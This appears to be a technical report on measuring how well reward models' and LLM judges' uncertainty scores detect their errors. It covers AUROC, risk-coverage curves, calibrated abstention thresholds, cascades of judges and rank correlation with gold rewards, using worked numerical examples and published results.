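Any reward model gives a margin without extra computation, so the margin's size is the natural baseline for a method that needs several models or several passes. The relevant comparison is between the AUROC of the margin's size alone, the ensemble spread alone, and both together. To combine them, one can fit a logistic regression on a separate set of labelled pairs to predict errors from the margin's size and the spread, then use its output as the uncertainty score on the test pairs.

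Including the combination of confidence and spread matters because a score that is weak on its own can still add information. Suppose that in every row of the example, half of the pairs have high spread and half have low spread, and the high-spread half contains 60% of the row's wrong judgments. The "both" row below ranks pairs by the error rate for their combination of confidence and spread.

| Uncertainty score | AUROC |
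|---|---|
| Margin only | 0.62 |
| Spread only | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.65 |

Someone who compared only the first two rows would discard the ensemble. Even so, an improvement of 0.03 may not justify training and running it.

Conversely, an ensemble can look informative on its own but add nothing to the margin. Suppose the members' margins have a standard deviation of 0.4 on every pair, so the disagreement in margins carries no information about errors. The spread of their *probabilities* still varies, because the Bradley–Terry curve is steepest near a probability of 0.5. Multiplying 0.4 by the slope, p(1 − p), gives a spread of about 0.10 at a confidence of 0.55 and 0.02 at 0.95. Ranking the pairs by this spread therefore reproduces the ranking by margin, with the same AUROC of 0.62.

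This is a reason for caution about the most direct recent measurement on preference data. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five models to output preference probabilities, each on a separate part of the public preference dataset UltraFeedback. They had a language model relabel the data, treated its labels as correct, and tested on 37,614 comparisons with unseen prompts. The variance of the five probabilities detected errors in their average with an AUROC of 0.670. The error rate was 24.3% overall, 8.0% in the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance and 40.6% in the tenth with the highest. Flagging the highest tenth would catch about 17% of the errors and 8% of the correct judgments.

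Variance is clearly informative there. But because it is a variance of probabilities, some of the 0.670 AUROC may come from the margin. The right baseline is the AUROC of the average prediction's closeness to 0.5 on the same comparisons.

Random selection is a weaker baseline, with an expected AUROC of 0.5. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain pairs to a more capable language model and gets higher preference accuracy than when it sends the same number of random pairs. It measures uncertainty with SNGP, which adds little computation because it needs only one model and one pass per pair. However, beating random selection shows only that a score contains some information about errors, and the margin usually does too.

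Disagreement can detect errors much better than margin on other tasks. *Wrong Together* (2026) studies groups of language models that stand in for human users. When the models estimated a difference rather than an absolute level, disagreement between them detected invalid estimates with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.63 for the margin of the most common response. Repeated sampling, pooled over all the models, did about as well, at 0.88. These errors were in estimates about groups of people, so the gap may be smaller when ranking two answers.

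Disagreement between reward models may be most useful on unusual answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found almost no correlation (−0.05) between two reward models' disagreement and the gold reward on ordinary answers, but a correlation of −0.70 on answers from a generator trained to find the models' weaknesses. An AUROC measured on ordinary pairs could therefore understate how useful an ensemble's disagreement is on unusual answers.

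### Published figures for judges

More results are available for language models used as judges, which read two answers and pick one. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, measured how well a judge's confidence separates the cases where it agrees with the human label from those where it doesn't. Their simplest score is the probability the judge gives to its own verdict, which corresponds to margin. Another score, "simulated annotators", is the average probability over five prompts, which show the judge labelled examples from different annotators. Their own method feeds the probabilities from many such prompts into a small neural network trained to rank agreements above disagreements. The table gives the range of AUROCs over three judges (Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B).

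| Dataset | Judge's own probability | Simulated annotators | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 0.58–0.60 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.67–0.71 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 0.53–0.55 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Chatbot Arena (open conversation) | 0.67–0.75 | 0.68–0.75 | 0.71–0.79 |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 0.58–0.63 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.64–0.70 |

Simulated annotators had a higher AUROC than the judge's own probability in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The gain was large on HH-RLHF, where the judge's own probability was barely better than chance, and tiny or negative on Chatbot Arena with the two larger judges. The trained network had the highest AUROC in every combination, but it requires several runs of the judge for each pair and about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset. The table counts every disagreement with human raters as an error, though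 some may not be mistakes.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial judge that returns a probability for each verdict and generates no text. They used one minus confidence as the uncertainty score. Its AUROC was 0.84 when the two answers had a similar style, but 0.76 when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. On the second kind of pair, the judge was 13.5 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6. Polished style thus misled the judge and made its confidence less useful for detecting the resulting errors.

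Asking other models may not reveal such mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines errors the same judge made with a confidence of at least 0.89, 12 from each of three test sets. Three other language models judged the same cases, giving 36 verdicts per test set, and repeated the wrong answer in 33, 35 and 36 of them. A baseline that assumed the models erred independently predicted about 18, 15 and 28. Margin would miss nearly all of these errors, and so would disagreement among the four models.

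The figures above, from 0.53 to 0.88, are not a reliable way to rank the methods, because they come from different tasks and sources of labels, and the models being tested made different mistakes.

### When the more accurate model has the lower AUROC

Each reward model's AUROC is computed on its own errors. A better model usually corrects the easy mistakes first, and these tend to be the ones it was unsure about. The mistakes that remain are harder to detect.

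Suppose a second reward model has the same confidence as the example model on every pair, but corrects 40 of the example model's mistakes in the group at 0.55 and 20 in the group at 0.65, without making any new ones.

| Model | Wrong judgments by confidence, from 0.55 to 0.95 | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90, 80, 60, 50, 40 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Improved | 50, 60, 60, 50, 40 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

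The improved model makes no more errors than the original at any level of confidence, so there is no reason to prefer the original. Yet its AUROC is close to chance, because its doubtful judgments became nearly as accurate as its confident ones and its confidence did not rise to match. A reader who saw only the last column would mistake this gain in accuracy for a failure of the model's uncertainty estimates.

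Any comparison between models should report accuracy alongside AUROC. Uncertainty *scores* are better compared by fixing one model and applying every score to the same judgments. This is harder with ensembles, because the average of five models can rank two answers differently from any single member. Comparing one member's margin on that member's errors with the spread on the ensemble's errors would change both the score and the judgments being scored. A clean comparison uses the average's judgments and scores them once by the average's margin and once by the spread. Resampling the test pairs and recomputing both AUROCs each time gives a confidence interval for their difference.

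AUROC also gives every mistake the same weight, so picking the slightly worse of two answers counts as much as preferring a harmful answer to a safe one. Formenti and colleagues partly address this with a separate measure that counts a reversed preference only if the oracle's probability is more than a chosen distance from 0.5. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes a related point about choosing which prompts to pass to a more trusted evaluator. A small margin is some evidence about whether the judge is right, but it is less useful for predicting how much a second opinion would help. When a quarter of 500 prompts could be checked, choosing by margin captured 5% of the possible gain over random choice, while asking the judge for confidence intervals and choosing the widest captured 26%.

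### Counting confident errors

An average over all comparisons can hide high-confidence errors, which matter most to a developer. In the example, 40 judgments with a confidence of 0.95 are wrong. That is 4% of all 1,000 pairs, 12.5% of the 320 errors and 20% of the 200 judgments at that confidence. People use "confident-error rate" for any of the three, so a report should state the denominator.

The choice of measure can change which judge looks better. Li and colleagues found that 12 to 21% of their cheaper judge's errors on preference pairs had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 25 to 41% of GPT-6's errors. That favors the cheaper judge, but GPT-6 makes fewer errors in total on difficult pairs, so it may still make fewer high-confidence errors. On the 3,744 items where the cheaper judge's confidence was at least 0.9 (averaged over both orders for pairs), the two judges were almost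 equally accurate, at 94.7% and 94.4%.

*RewardUQ* uses the first denominator, all pairs. It counts a judgment as confident if the intervals around the two answers' scores don't overlap. Suppose the judgments in the example's top two groups are confident by this definition.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 310 | 90 |
| Unconfident | 370 | 230 |

The ETH researchers combine these counts into one ranking score. Let CT and CF be the numbers of confident right (true) and confident wrong (false) judgments, and T and F the totals of right and wrong ones. Then

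$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha = \frac{CT}{T+\alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F+\alpha T}$$

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the score gives to plain accuracy. At α = 0, the score is the share of right judgments that are confident minus the share of wrong judgments that are confident, which here is 310/680 − 90/320 = 0.175. This difference, known as Youden's index, is also the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal when the developer flags the other three groups. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2, which gives a score of 310/744 − 90/456 = 0.219.

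Both numbers depend on the width of the intervals. Narrower intervals overlap less often, so more groups count as confident even though the model's judgments and the order of its uncertainty scores stay the same.

| Groups called confident | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.120 |
| Top two | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.220 |
| Top three | 0.193 | 0.276 | 0.300 |
| Top four | 0.119 | 0.262 | 0.340 |
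| All five | 0 | 0.212 | 0.360 |

The AUROC is 0.62 in every row. The last row describes a model whose judgments are all confident. It scores almost as well as the version with two confident groups at α = 0.2, and it scores best at α = 1. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that α = 1 puts too much weight on accuracy and that α = 0 ignores it, and uses 0.2 as a compromise. The example suggests that 0.2 still gives substantial credit for accuracy alone.

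Some differences between models don't affect the score. Two models could each judge 100 pairs correctly and 10 incorrectly, with one confident in 40 of its correct judgments and 2 of its wrong ones, and the other in 70 and 5. Both would score 0.2 at α = 0, although the second makes more than twice as many confident errors. At α = 1, the score ignores whether unconfident judgments are right or wrong, so a model gets no credit for being unconfident about the pairs it gets wrong. At any α, the score treats intervals that barely separate the same as intervals that are far apart. In the example with 90 confident errors, all of them could be in the group at 0.95, where they would do the most damage, without changing the result.

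### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ* used this score to compare four ways of attaching intervals to a reward model:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads on one frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, which adjust the whole network with few added parameters
- Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction 20 times with random parts of the final representation switched off
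- a Bayesian posterior over a single linear head

The researchers started from either general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench. To choose settings such as the learning rate, they discarded settings that gave poorly calibrated probabilities or bounds, then picked the remaining one with the highest ranking score at α = 0.2.

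The Bayesian head had the highest AUROC in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it when the training data was UltraFeedback. The starting model made the biggest difference. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better with a Skywork model. With plain Qwen3, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which retrain the network. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

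The Skywork models' advantage comes partly from accuracy, which directly raises the ranking score. They ranked more pairs correctly and also made more confident correct judgments. The interval scaling also differed between methods. The half-width was 2 times the uncertainty estimate for the small heads and dropout, but 0.5 times for the Bayesian head. Other multipliers could have moved the methods to different points on their ROC curves and perhaps changed their order.

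The comparison also lacks a margin-only baseline. Two intervals fail to overlap when

$$|\text{margin}| > \beta\,(u_1 + u_2)$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the uncertainty estimates for the two answers and β is the multiplier. If every answer had the same u, this would be a simple threshold on the margin, which is how the example reached 0.175. A method could therefore get a good ranking score even if its uncertainty estimates contained no information. Running the same test with a constant u would reveal how much they add, and the AUROC of $(u_1+u_2)/|\text{margin}|$ would remove the need to pick a β.

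The study left out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the many other things that affect policy training. The ranking therefore does not establish which method would produce the best policy.

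## Risk–coverage curves for selective judgment

AUROC measures how well an uncertainty score separates wrong judgments from right ones, but not how many mistakes remain once a developer acts on the score. The usual way to act on it is selective judgment. The reward model, or a language model serving as a judge, rules only on pairs whose uncertainty is at or below a threshold t, and the other pairs go to a stronger judge or a person. Coverage is the share of pairs that the model judges itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those pairs. If u is the uncertainty score and e is 1 for a wrong judgment and 0 for a right one, then

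$$\text{coverage}(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{u_i\le t\},\qquad \text{risk}(t)=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}\{u_i\le t\}}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{u_i\le t\}}$$

*Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a given model and coverage, withholding the pairs with the highest expected error gives the lowest selective risk, with ties at the threshold broken at random. Nobody knows a pair's true expected error, so the uncertainty score has to substitute for it, and a risk–coverage curve shows how well it does.

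### Tracing the curve

In the example with 1,000 pairs, the developer starts with only the most confident group and adds the others one at a time. The last column shows the results for a perfect confidence score, with which the developer would withhold every wrong judgment before any right one.

| Confidence of accepted pairs | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Selective risk | Risk with perfect rejection |
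|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 40 of 200 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.85 and above | 40% | 90 of 400 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 0.75 and above | 60% | 150 of 600 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.65 and above | 80% | 230 of 800 | 0.2875 | 0.15 |
| All | 100% | 320 of 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Even if the developer withholds four pairs in five, the risk falls only from 0.32 to 0.20. A developer who needs a risk of 0.10 can't get it from this model at any of these thresholds.

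The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. Here it is the mean of the five risks, 0.257. Random rejection leaves the average risk at 0.32 at every coverage, so its area is 0.32. Perfect rejection gives an area of 0.094. The excess AURC is the observed area minus the perfect one, which is 0.163. The example's score achieves 28% of the possible improvement from random to perfect rejection.

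These values depend on the number of points. Using a point for every pair, rather than five points, would lower the area for perfect rejection from 0.094 to about 0.058. Areas from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers computed them the same way.

### Accuracy and uncertainty in one number

The curve ends at the model's overall error rate, so a more accurate model tends to have a lower AURC even if its uncertainty score is poor. The improved model from the previous section, which corrects 60 of the example model's least confident mistakes, illustrates this.

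| Model | Error rate | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.257 | 0.163 |
| Improved | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.240 | 0.173 |

The improved model has a better AURC than the original, although its uncertainty score is barely better than chance at finding its remaining errors. Its excess AURC is worse, although its risk is the same or lower at every coverage. Subtracting the perfect curve doesn't remove the effect of accuracy, because that curve also depends on the error rate.

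*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* separates the two influences at a fixed coverage c. If r₀ is the error rate before any change to the model, the risk afterwards is

$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of accepted ones. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong. In the example at 60% coverage, 170 of the 400 withheld judgments are wrong, so $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 0.425. No answers have changed, so $G_{\text{ans}}$ is 0, and the formula gives 0.533 − 0.283 = 0.25, as in the table.

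The researchers used this formula to study language models trained to decline questions they would probably get wrong. One such method, TruthRL, had lower risk than withholding the original model's low-confidence answers. When a weak confidence score determined which answers to withhold, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 84% for TruthRL. With a stronger score, the figure was about 85%, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving more correct answers. Comparing risk alone would have made all of that advantage look like better knowledge of when to abstain.

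### The generalized-risk version

Selective risk is the number of accepted mistakes divided by the number of accepted pairs. Generalized risk divides the same count by the number of all pairs, which gives the share of all pairs that the model accepts and gets wrong. In the example, generalized risk takes the values 0.04, 0.09, 0.15, 0.23 and 0.32. Their mean is the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), 0.166. Random rejection would give 0.192 and perfect rejection 0.088.

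Changing the denominator changes how much each mistake matters. Suppose all 1,000 pairs had different uncertainty scores, and the curve had a point for each. A mistake on the pair the model was most confident about would add 0.0075 to AURC, about eleven times as much as a mistake in the middle of the ranking, because it would count towards the risk at every coverage, including those where the model has accepted only a few pairs. The same mistake would add 0.001 to AUGRC, only twice as much as one in the middle. AURC can therefore depend heavily on a few pairs at the top, some of which may have wrong labels.

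AUGRC also has an exact relation to AUROC. If straight lines join the points, starting from zero, and ε is the error rate, then

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mathrm{AUROC})+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

The AUGRC for the example is 0.134, which is lower than the mean of the five points because it includes the part of the curve below 20% coverage. AUGRC adds no information to a report that already gives the error rate and the AUROC, because it can be calculated from them. It is useful as a single number for comparing whole systems, where accuracy *should* count. The improved model has a five-point AUGRC of 0.150, better than the original's 0.166.

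### When one coverage is enough

The area under the curve averages risk over thresholds that a developer may never use. Suppose a second uncertainty score sorts the example model's pairs into five groups of 200, from most to least certain, with 60, 55, 50, 55 and 100 mistakes. Its AURC is 0.29, clearly worse than the first score's 0.257. But if reviewers can check 20% of the pairs, the relevant point is 80% coverage, where the second score has a risk of 0.275 and the first 0.2875. The second score is better for that developer because it is good at finding the fifth of pairs with the most mistakes, even though it ranks the rest badly.

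Risk figures at different coverages are hard to compare. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* gives a hypothetical example of one model that attempts only 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that attempts 80% and gets 90% right. The second model might do just as well as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so researchers should compare selective risk at the same coverage.

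If the review budget is fixed, the developer can set the threshold from the uncertainty scores alone. To keep 60% of pairs, they accept every pair whose score is at or below the 60th percentile of scores on a sample. Ferrara and colleagues similarly set their threshold at a quantile of estimated risk on held-out data. Such a threshold controls how many pairs go to reviewers, but not how many of the accepted pairs the reward model gets wrong.

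The error rate of the whole system also depends on who judges the withheld pairs. If the model keeps 60% of the example's pairs and a stronger judge errs on 10% of the rest, the kept pairs contribute 0.15 to the total error rate and the withheld pairs contribute 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, for a total of 0.19. The 10% must be measured on the withheld pairs, because they may be harder than average for the stronger judge too.

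### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Other developers need to limit the risk and will accept whatever coverage results. They can choose the threshold on a calibration set, a sample of labelled pairs held out from both training and testing. If they take the loosest threshold at which the observed risk is below the target, the true risk may still be above it, because this choice favors thresholds whose observed risk is low by luck.

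An upper confidence bound allows for this. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest true risk at which the probability of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer is still at least a chosen level, such as 10%. If the example table were a calibration set, the bounds would be as follows.

| Coverage | Observed risk | 90% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.241 |
| 40% | 0.225 | 0.254 |
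| 60% | 0.25 | 0.274 |
| 80% | 0.2875 | 0.309 |
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.340 |

With a target risk of 0.26, the obvious method would accept 60% of pairs. The bound allows only 40%.

Each bound holds with 90% confidence for a threshold chosen in advance. A developer who checks hundreds of thresholds and keeps the best one has many chances to pick one whose bound is wrong. One remedy is fixed-sequence testing, in which the developer starts from the strictest threshold, loosens it in a set order, and stops at the first threshold that fails the test. The developer can certify a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes, which happens at most 10% of the time.

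To certify with 90% confidence that risk is at most 0.10, the developer needs at least 22 accepted calibration pairs, even if the model judges all of them correctly. For a risk of at most 0.05 at the same confidence, the minimum is 45.

The argument also requires the new pairs and the calibration pairs to be independent draws from the same distribution, or at least exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. The argument holds however bad the uncertainty score is, but a bad score reduces coverage because fewer thresholds pass the test.

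### A cascade of judges with a 90% success rate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied this procedure to language models that choose between two answers. A cheap judge, Mistral-7B, sees each pair first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If GPT-4 is also unsure, the system abstains. Confidence comes from the simulated annotators described in the previous section. The researchers set the thresholds on 500 labelled pairs and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

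On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the target was 85% agreement with human labels, a risk of 0.15. The cascade averaged 85.8% agreement at 63.2% coverage, while GPT-4 without abstention agreed with people on about 78% of pairs. The cascade met the target in 91% of the splits, close to the 90% that the method guarantees. On summaries of Reddit posts, the target was 90% agreement, and the cascade met it in 90.8% of splits at 55.7% coverage.

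The baselines show why both calibration and the confidence bound matter. When Jung and colleagues treated GPT-4's confidence as calibrated and accepted everything above 0.85, they kept 95.2% of the Chatbot Arena pairs but met the target in only 0.1% of splits. When they chose GPT-4's threshold by observed risk, without a confidence bound, they met the target in 54.4% of splits, close to the half one would expect from a threshold placed right at the limit.

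The withheld pairs were also harder for people. The researchers collected three to five human labels per pair, and the share that agreed with the majority was 0.90 for accepted pairs and 0.82 for withheld ones. A single person's label would therefore not reliably settle all of the withheld pairs.

### Higher coverage with a weaker promise

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, aim for higher coverage with a less cautious rule. They run the judge on both orders of the two answers, average the two preference probabilities, and use the entropy of the average as the uncertainty score. A judge that favors whichever answer comes first gets an average near 0.5 and therefore high uncertainty. SCOPE then takes the loosest threshold at which

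$$\text{accepted errors}\;\le\;\alpha\times\text{accepted pairs}-1$$

where α is the target risk. With α = 0.26, this rule accepts 60% of the example's pairs, because 150 errors is below the limit of 155. The confidence bound accepted 40%. The difference arises because SCOPE aims to keep the risk below the target on average over possible calibration sets, while *Trust or Escalate* aims to keep it below the target for at least 90% of them.

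The researchers tested a target of 0.10 on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks. They used half the pairs for calibration and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The table gives the coverage. The last judge in the table is a model trained specifically to compare answers, and the others are general-purpose language models.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
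| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 38.0% | 99.6% | 39.5% |

The average risk was between 0.094 and 0.099 in every case. The very high coverage on RewardBench comes mostly from accuracy. The Skywork judge erred on only 9.6% of all those pairs, so it could have met the target by judging every pair. On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark of reasoning and coding, the two smaller Qwen judges kept 2.3% and 11.4% of pairs.

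Even when the average risk is just below the target, many individual calibrations can exceed it. For the Skywork judge on MT-Bench, the risk averaged 0.098 across splits, with a standard deviation of 0.023. If it was roughly normally distributed, it exceeded the 0.10 target in nearly half of the splits. A developer usually calibrates once, so the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* is closer to what they need.

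Even the guarantee about the average is doubtful as a theorem. Badshah and colleagues state that it holds for any uncertainty score, but a simple case contradicts this. Suppose the scores are random numbers and the error rate is 0.32, so any accepted set has a true risk of 0.32. With a target of 0.26, the rule is satisfied whenever the four calibration pairs with the lowest scores are all right, which occurs 21% of the time. SCOPE then accepts some new pairs, at a risk of 0.32. The proof treats the calibration pairs and the new pair as interchangeable after the threshold is set, although the threshold depends on the calibration pairs' labels and not on the new pair's. The measured risks suggest that the effect is small when the score is informative and there are 1,000 calibration pairs.

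Badshah and colleagues also report that SCOPE accepts up to 2.4 times as many judgments as a baseline that uses the observed risk. But the baseline takes its confidence from one order of the answers, while SCOPE uses both orders, so part of the gain may come from the better uncertainty score. On MT-Bench, SCOPE kept 25 to 54% of pairs, while the older method from *Trust or Escalate* kept 17 to 23%. This comparison has a similar problem, because they gave the older method a confidence score with only three possible values, the vote shares of five simulated annotators, instead of the average probability that Jung and colleagues preferred.

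### Searching the web before abstaining

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, also use the Clopper–Pearson bound, but with 95% confidence. Their judge decides whether a single answer to a factual question is true or false, rather than comparing two answers. If it is uncertain, it receives the top three results of a web search and judges again under a second threshold. If it is still uncertain, it abstains.

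The experiment used 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and split them in half 100 times. The table shows results at a target risk of 0.20, with Qwen3-8B both answering the questions and judging the answers.

| Dataset | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Risk with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 0.16 |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 0.18 |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 0.18 |

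At a target of 0.10, coverage with search fell to 63% on TriviaQA and 4% on HotpotQA.

The researchers attribute the gain to the retrieved evidence, but much of the increase in coverage from 5% to 74% may come from the different prompt. When they ran the second prompt on HotpotQA as a control, with the space for search results left empty, coverage was already 57%.

The main results also lack a correction for the search over thresholds. The method tries every combination of two thresholds and keeps the one with the highest coverage, but applies the 95% bound to each combination as if it were the only one. The paper also reports corrected results, in which coverage at a target of 0.20 falls from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. The correction is probably too strict, since neighboring thresholds accept nearly the same cases, but only the corrected results come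 with the full guarantee.

### Agreement with which labels?

All these guarantees limit disagreement with the labels in the calibration set. *Trust or Escalate* uses the majority vote as the label when several people judged a pair, and the single rater's choice otherwise. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, most raters prefer a confident wrong answer. A reward model that makes the same mistake would have zero observed risk against the majority labels and could pass with full coverage.

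The choice of labels can also determine whether the model judges anything. The main results in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* use labels from a language model that checks each answer against a reference. With those labels, a Qwen3-14B judge covered 56% of Natural Questions at a target risk of 0.15. With labels that required an exact match, it covered none, because many correct answers were worded differently from the reference.

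Random label errors mostly reduce coverage, because they set a minimum on the measured risk. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of SCOPE's calibration labels on MT-Bench, the Llama judge's coverage fell from 55% to 15%, and its risk against the unflipped labels fell to 0.053.

### When the new pairs are different

Badshah and colleagues also set SCOPE's threshold on one benchmark and used it on another. Thresholds from RewardBench, where judging is easier, led to risks of 0.157 to 0.193 on MT-Bench and 0.149 to 0.203 on Chatbot Arena, up to about twice the target of 0.10. Thresholds from MT-Bench led to risks of only 0.035 to 0.053 on RewardBench, so SCOPE withheld judgment on more pairs than necessary. Smaller shifts can be harmless, as when Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one set of chatbots, tested on answers from another, and still met their target in more than 90%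 of runs.

Optimization produces a more dangerous shift because it favors answers that the reward model has overrated. The reward model can therefore make more confident errors on the policy's new answers than it did on the calibration pairs. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* warns that changing the model that writes the answers breaks the assumption behind the calibration and requires recalibration, and a training run changes that model at every update.

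Suppose a developer has certified the example model at 40% coverage with a risk of at most 0.26. During training, the number of wrong judgments in the most confident group rises from 40 to 80, while the confidence values stay the same. The risk among accepted pairs is now 130/400, or 0.325. Coverage is still 40% and there is no sign of the change in the model's output, so the developer can detect it only by labelling a fresh sample of accepted pairs from the current policy.

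## Rank correlation between uncertainty and the gap to a gold reward

AUROC and risk–coverage curves weight every wrong judgment equally, and they count a correct judgment as error-free even if its margin is several times too large. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves to update the policy, so the size of an error matters too.

The gap to the gold reward on a pair is d = m − g, where m is the reward model's margin and g is the gold margin. The size of the error is |d|. If the model's uncertainty tracks its error, pairs with larger |d| will tend to have higher uncertainty scores. A rank correlation between the two tests for this without assuming that the gap grows in proportion to the uncertainty.

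Spearman's correlation ranks the n test pairs by uncertainty and again by |d|, then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i (\text{difference in ranks})_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's correlation takes two test pairs at a time. If C is the number of combinations in which the more uncertain pair also has the larger gap, and D is the number in which it has the smaller one, then

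$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Both range from −1 to 1 and average 0 for a random score, but they can differ a lot. The table lists five test pairs from least to most uncertain.

| Ranks of the gaps | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the score ranks four of the five pairs correctly relative to each other, but the pair with the lowest uncertainty has the largest gap. Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so this one confident error reduces it to zero.

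AUROC is closely related to Kendall's correlation. If each judgment is simply right or wrong, and we count only combinations of a wrong judgment with a right one, then (C − D) divided by the number of combinations equals 2 × AUROC − 1. This is 0.24 for the example with 1,000 pairs.

### Why the gap needs margins

Preference probabilities depend only on the margin, which is the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a reward model's scores can contain a different arbitrary offset for each prompt. Subtracting a gold score from the model's score on a single answer would mix the error with this offset. Comparing the model's margin with the gold margin cancels the offset.

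The same applies to ensemble spread. Suppose one member scores the two answers in a pair 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 6. They differ by 5 on each answer, but both give a margin of 1. The spread on the margin is zero, because

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_A-s_B)=\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B)$$

and the covariance term removes whatever the two answers share. *RewardUQ* takes the spread on each answer separately, which leaves out this term. In the example, each answer would have a standard deviation of 3.5, so the two intervals would overlap widely even though the members agree completely. The training term that it adds to prevent this penalizes the square of the two scores' sum, which is 9 for the first member and 169 for the second. But the penalty applies only to training pairs, so offsets may reappear on new prompts.

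Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, checked whether offsets explain the disagreement in a real ensemble. They trained a two-billion-parameter reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs, then attached nine more output heads and trained only the heads. On four categories of RewardBench, the variance of the ten scores for the preferred answer averaged more than 4. The margins also varied substantially between heads, so the heads were not just shifted copies of one another. The researchers conclude that the heads had learned different preferences. They may be right, but the added heads were trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the variance may come from their random starting weights or from differences in scale between heads.

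### Matching the scales

The units of a gold reward are often arbitrary. One model's margins may run from −2 to 2 and another's from −20 to 20, so the difference between them would mostly reflect the larger set. Researchers have to rescale one set by a constant before subtracting, and the choice of constant can reverse the result.

Suppose a gold model gives a margin of 1 in favor of the truly better answer on all 1,000 pairs in the example. When the reward model is right at a confidence of 0.95, its margin is 2.94 and the gap |d| is 1.94. When it is wrong at that confidence, the gold margin has the opposite sign, so the gap is 3.94. The table shows the average |d| in each row, and the Spearman correlation between |d| and one minus confidence over all the pairs, for three ways of scaling the reward model's margins.

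| Confidence | Unscaled | Equal standard deviations (× 0.61) | Least squares (× 0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 0.85 | 1.23 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 2.34 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Spearman | −0.35 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

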